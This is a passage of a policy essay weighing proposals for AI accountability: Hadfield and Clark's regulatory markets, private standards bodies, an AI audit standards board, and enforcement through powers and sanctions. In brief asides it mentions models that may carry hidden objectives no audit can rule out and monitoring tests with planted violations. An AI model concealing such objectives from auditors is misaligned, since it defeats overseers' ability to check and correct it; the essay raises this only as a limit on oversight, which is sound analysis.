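Hadfield and Clark call it a "false hope" that standards bodies will supply the technical detail. They observe that these bodies have responded to risk-based laws with management procedures. Their more basic objection is that decisions about fairness belong to people who answer to the public. Engineers could safely write the standard for steam boilers on their own because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but people don't agree on what makes a lending model fair.

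Hadfield and Clark's own account of China suggests that the first objection is too strong. A Chinese standards committee has set numerical limits for generative AI. Developers must prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The committee could write these limits because the government had already decided which content it opposed. However, developers write their own questions, so a poor model could pass if the questions are easy.

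Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets as an alternative. A government would set outcomes and license several private regulators that could show they achieve them. Every bank would have to buy one regulator's services. For example, the government might set a minimum level of access to credit. One regulator might require automated sampling of a bank's decisions, while another might use human review panels. Banks could switch regulators based on price and convenience, and a regulator that missed the government's targets would risk losing its licence.

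Licensing private regulators has advantages while mechanisms are immature. Several methods can compete, and investors have a reason to fund new ones. The government can also supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Different countries could license the same regulator without agreeing on goals.

But the government still needs a way to measure outcomes, and it often lacks one. A bank doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell from its records alone how many refusals were wrong. In their example of testing models for help with biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark leave an expert group to judge what counts as "high confidence" that a model is safe. They also concede that an industry with only two or three companies may be too small for a competitive market of regulators, which is a serious problem for the most advanced AI. Private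 regulators would also have an incentive to be lenient with their customers. Clark works for Anthropic, which such regulators might oversee.

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards as the best realistic option. They accept that standards bodies are open to capture, but think governments are slower, know less and cannot easily write rules that apply across borders. They point out that if civil society groups make up 15% of participants and almost all of them object, a committee can still reach "consensus" as long as it has tried to resolve their objections. Requiring consensus within each group would prevent this, but would also give each group a veto. The delays in European standards weaken the claim that standards bodies are fast.

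Manheim and colleagues want a permanent AI audit standards board, which they compare to the boards that write accounting standards, to update methods as the technology changes. The board would also tell auditors to examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, since some problems leave no visible trace in the finished model. Such a board seems a good way to manage details that need frequent changes, such as the number of violations an auditor plants in a monitoring test. But it would still need the backing of another body with authority. American accounting standards have force largely because the Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to follow them.

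Any of these bodies would benefit from more public technical research. Hadfield and Clark cite an estimate that only 2% of AI research concerns safety, and a call by leading researchers to spend a third of research funding on it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that government engineers would produce the necessary inventions, but the US National Security Agency designed SHA-256, the hash function in many tamper-evident logs, and NIST published it as a federal standard. Public research is particularly useful for shared tests and reference implementations, which help everyone but earn their developers little money.

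The AI companies made their own proposal at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged governments not to "splinter" into different regimes. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the idea, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. It also recommends that the standards cover companies' behaviour, such as whether they give competitors fair access to computing power. Brookings, a think tank, discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors.

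There are precedents for enforcing international standards. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted. National banking regulators enforce the capital rules known as Basel III. The internet runs largely on voluntary protocols, so Brookings goes too far in saying that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion, but market pressure does much less to enforce standards for accountability.

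### Powers and sanctions

Some critics would object to starting with technical mechanisms, because accountability depends mainly on someone having the power to demand answers and punish bad conduct. No log or proof can supply that power. New York City's experience with Local Law 144 supports this view. The measure the law required was ready, but the city rarely checked whether employers used it, and the penalty for a first violation was at most $500.

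Two older failures that Hadfield and Clark discuss also suggest that technical methods and standards are not enough without effective oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had plenty of data and methods, but the law shielded them from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them. Aviation had detailed technical standards before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, but the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was inadequate.

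Yet regulators can't easily use their powers without evidence. New York's officials could fine an employer only after finding out that it used a covered tool, and the law gave them no list of employers that did. The audit gap is similar, because even a regulator with every legal power couldn't prove that a model has no hidden objectives.

Good records can also make weak powers more effective. Regulators have few staff and must choose their cases, but a refused applicant who holds a signed record can go to an ombudsman or a court without waiting for an inspection. The rewritten clause should therefore carry its own penalties. For instance, if a lender cannot produce a valid record, the law could presume that the refusal was wrong and require the lender to reconsider it. Lenders would then have a reason to keep valid records even if they were never inspected.
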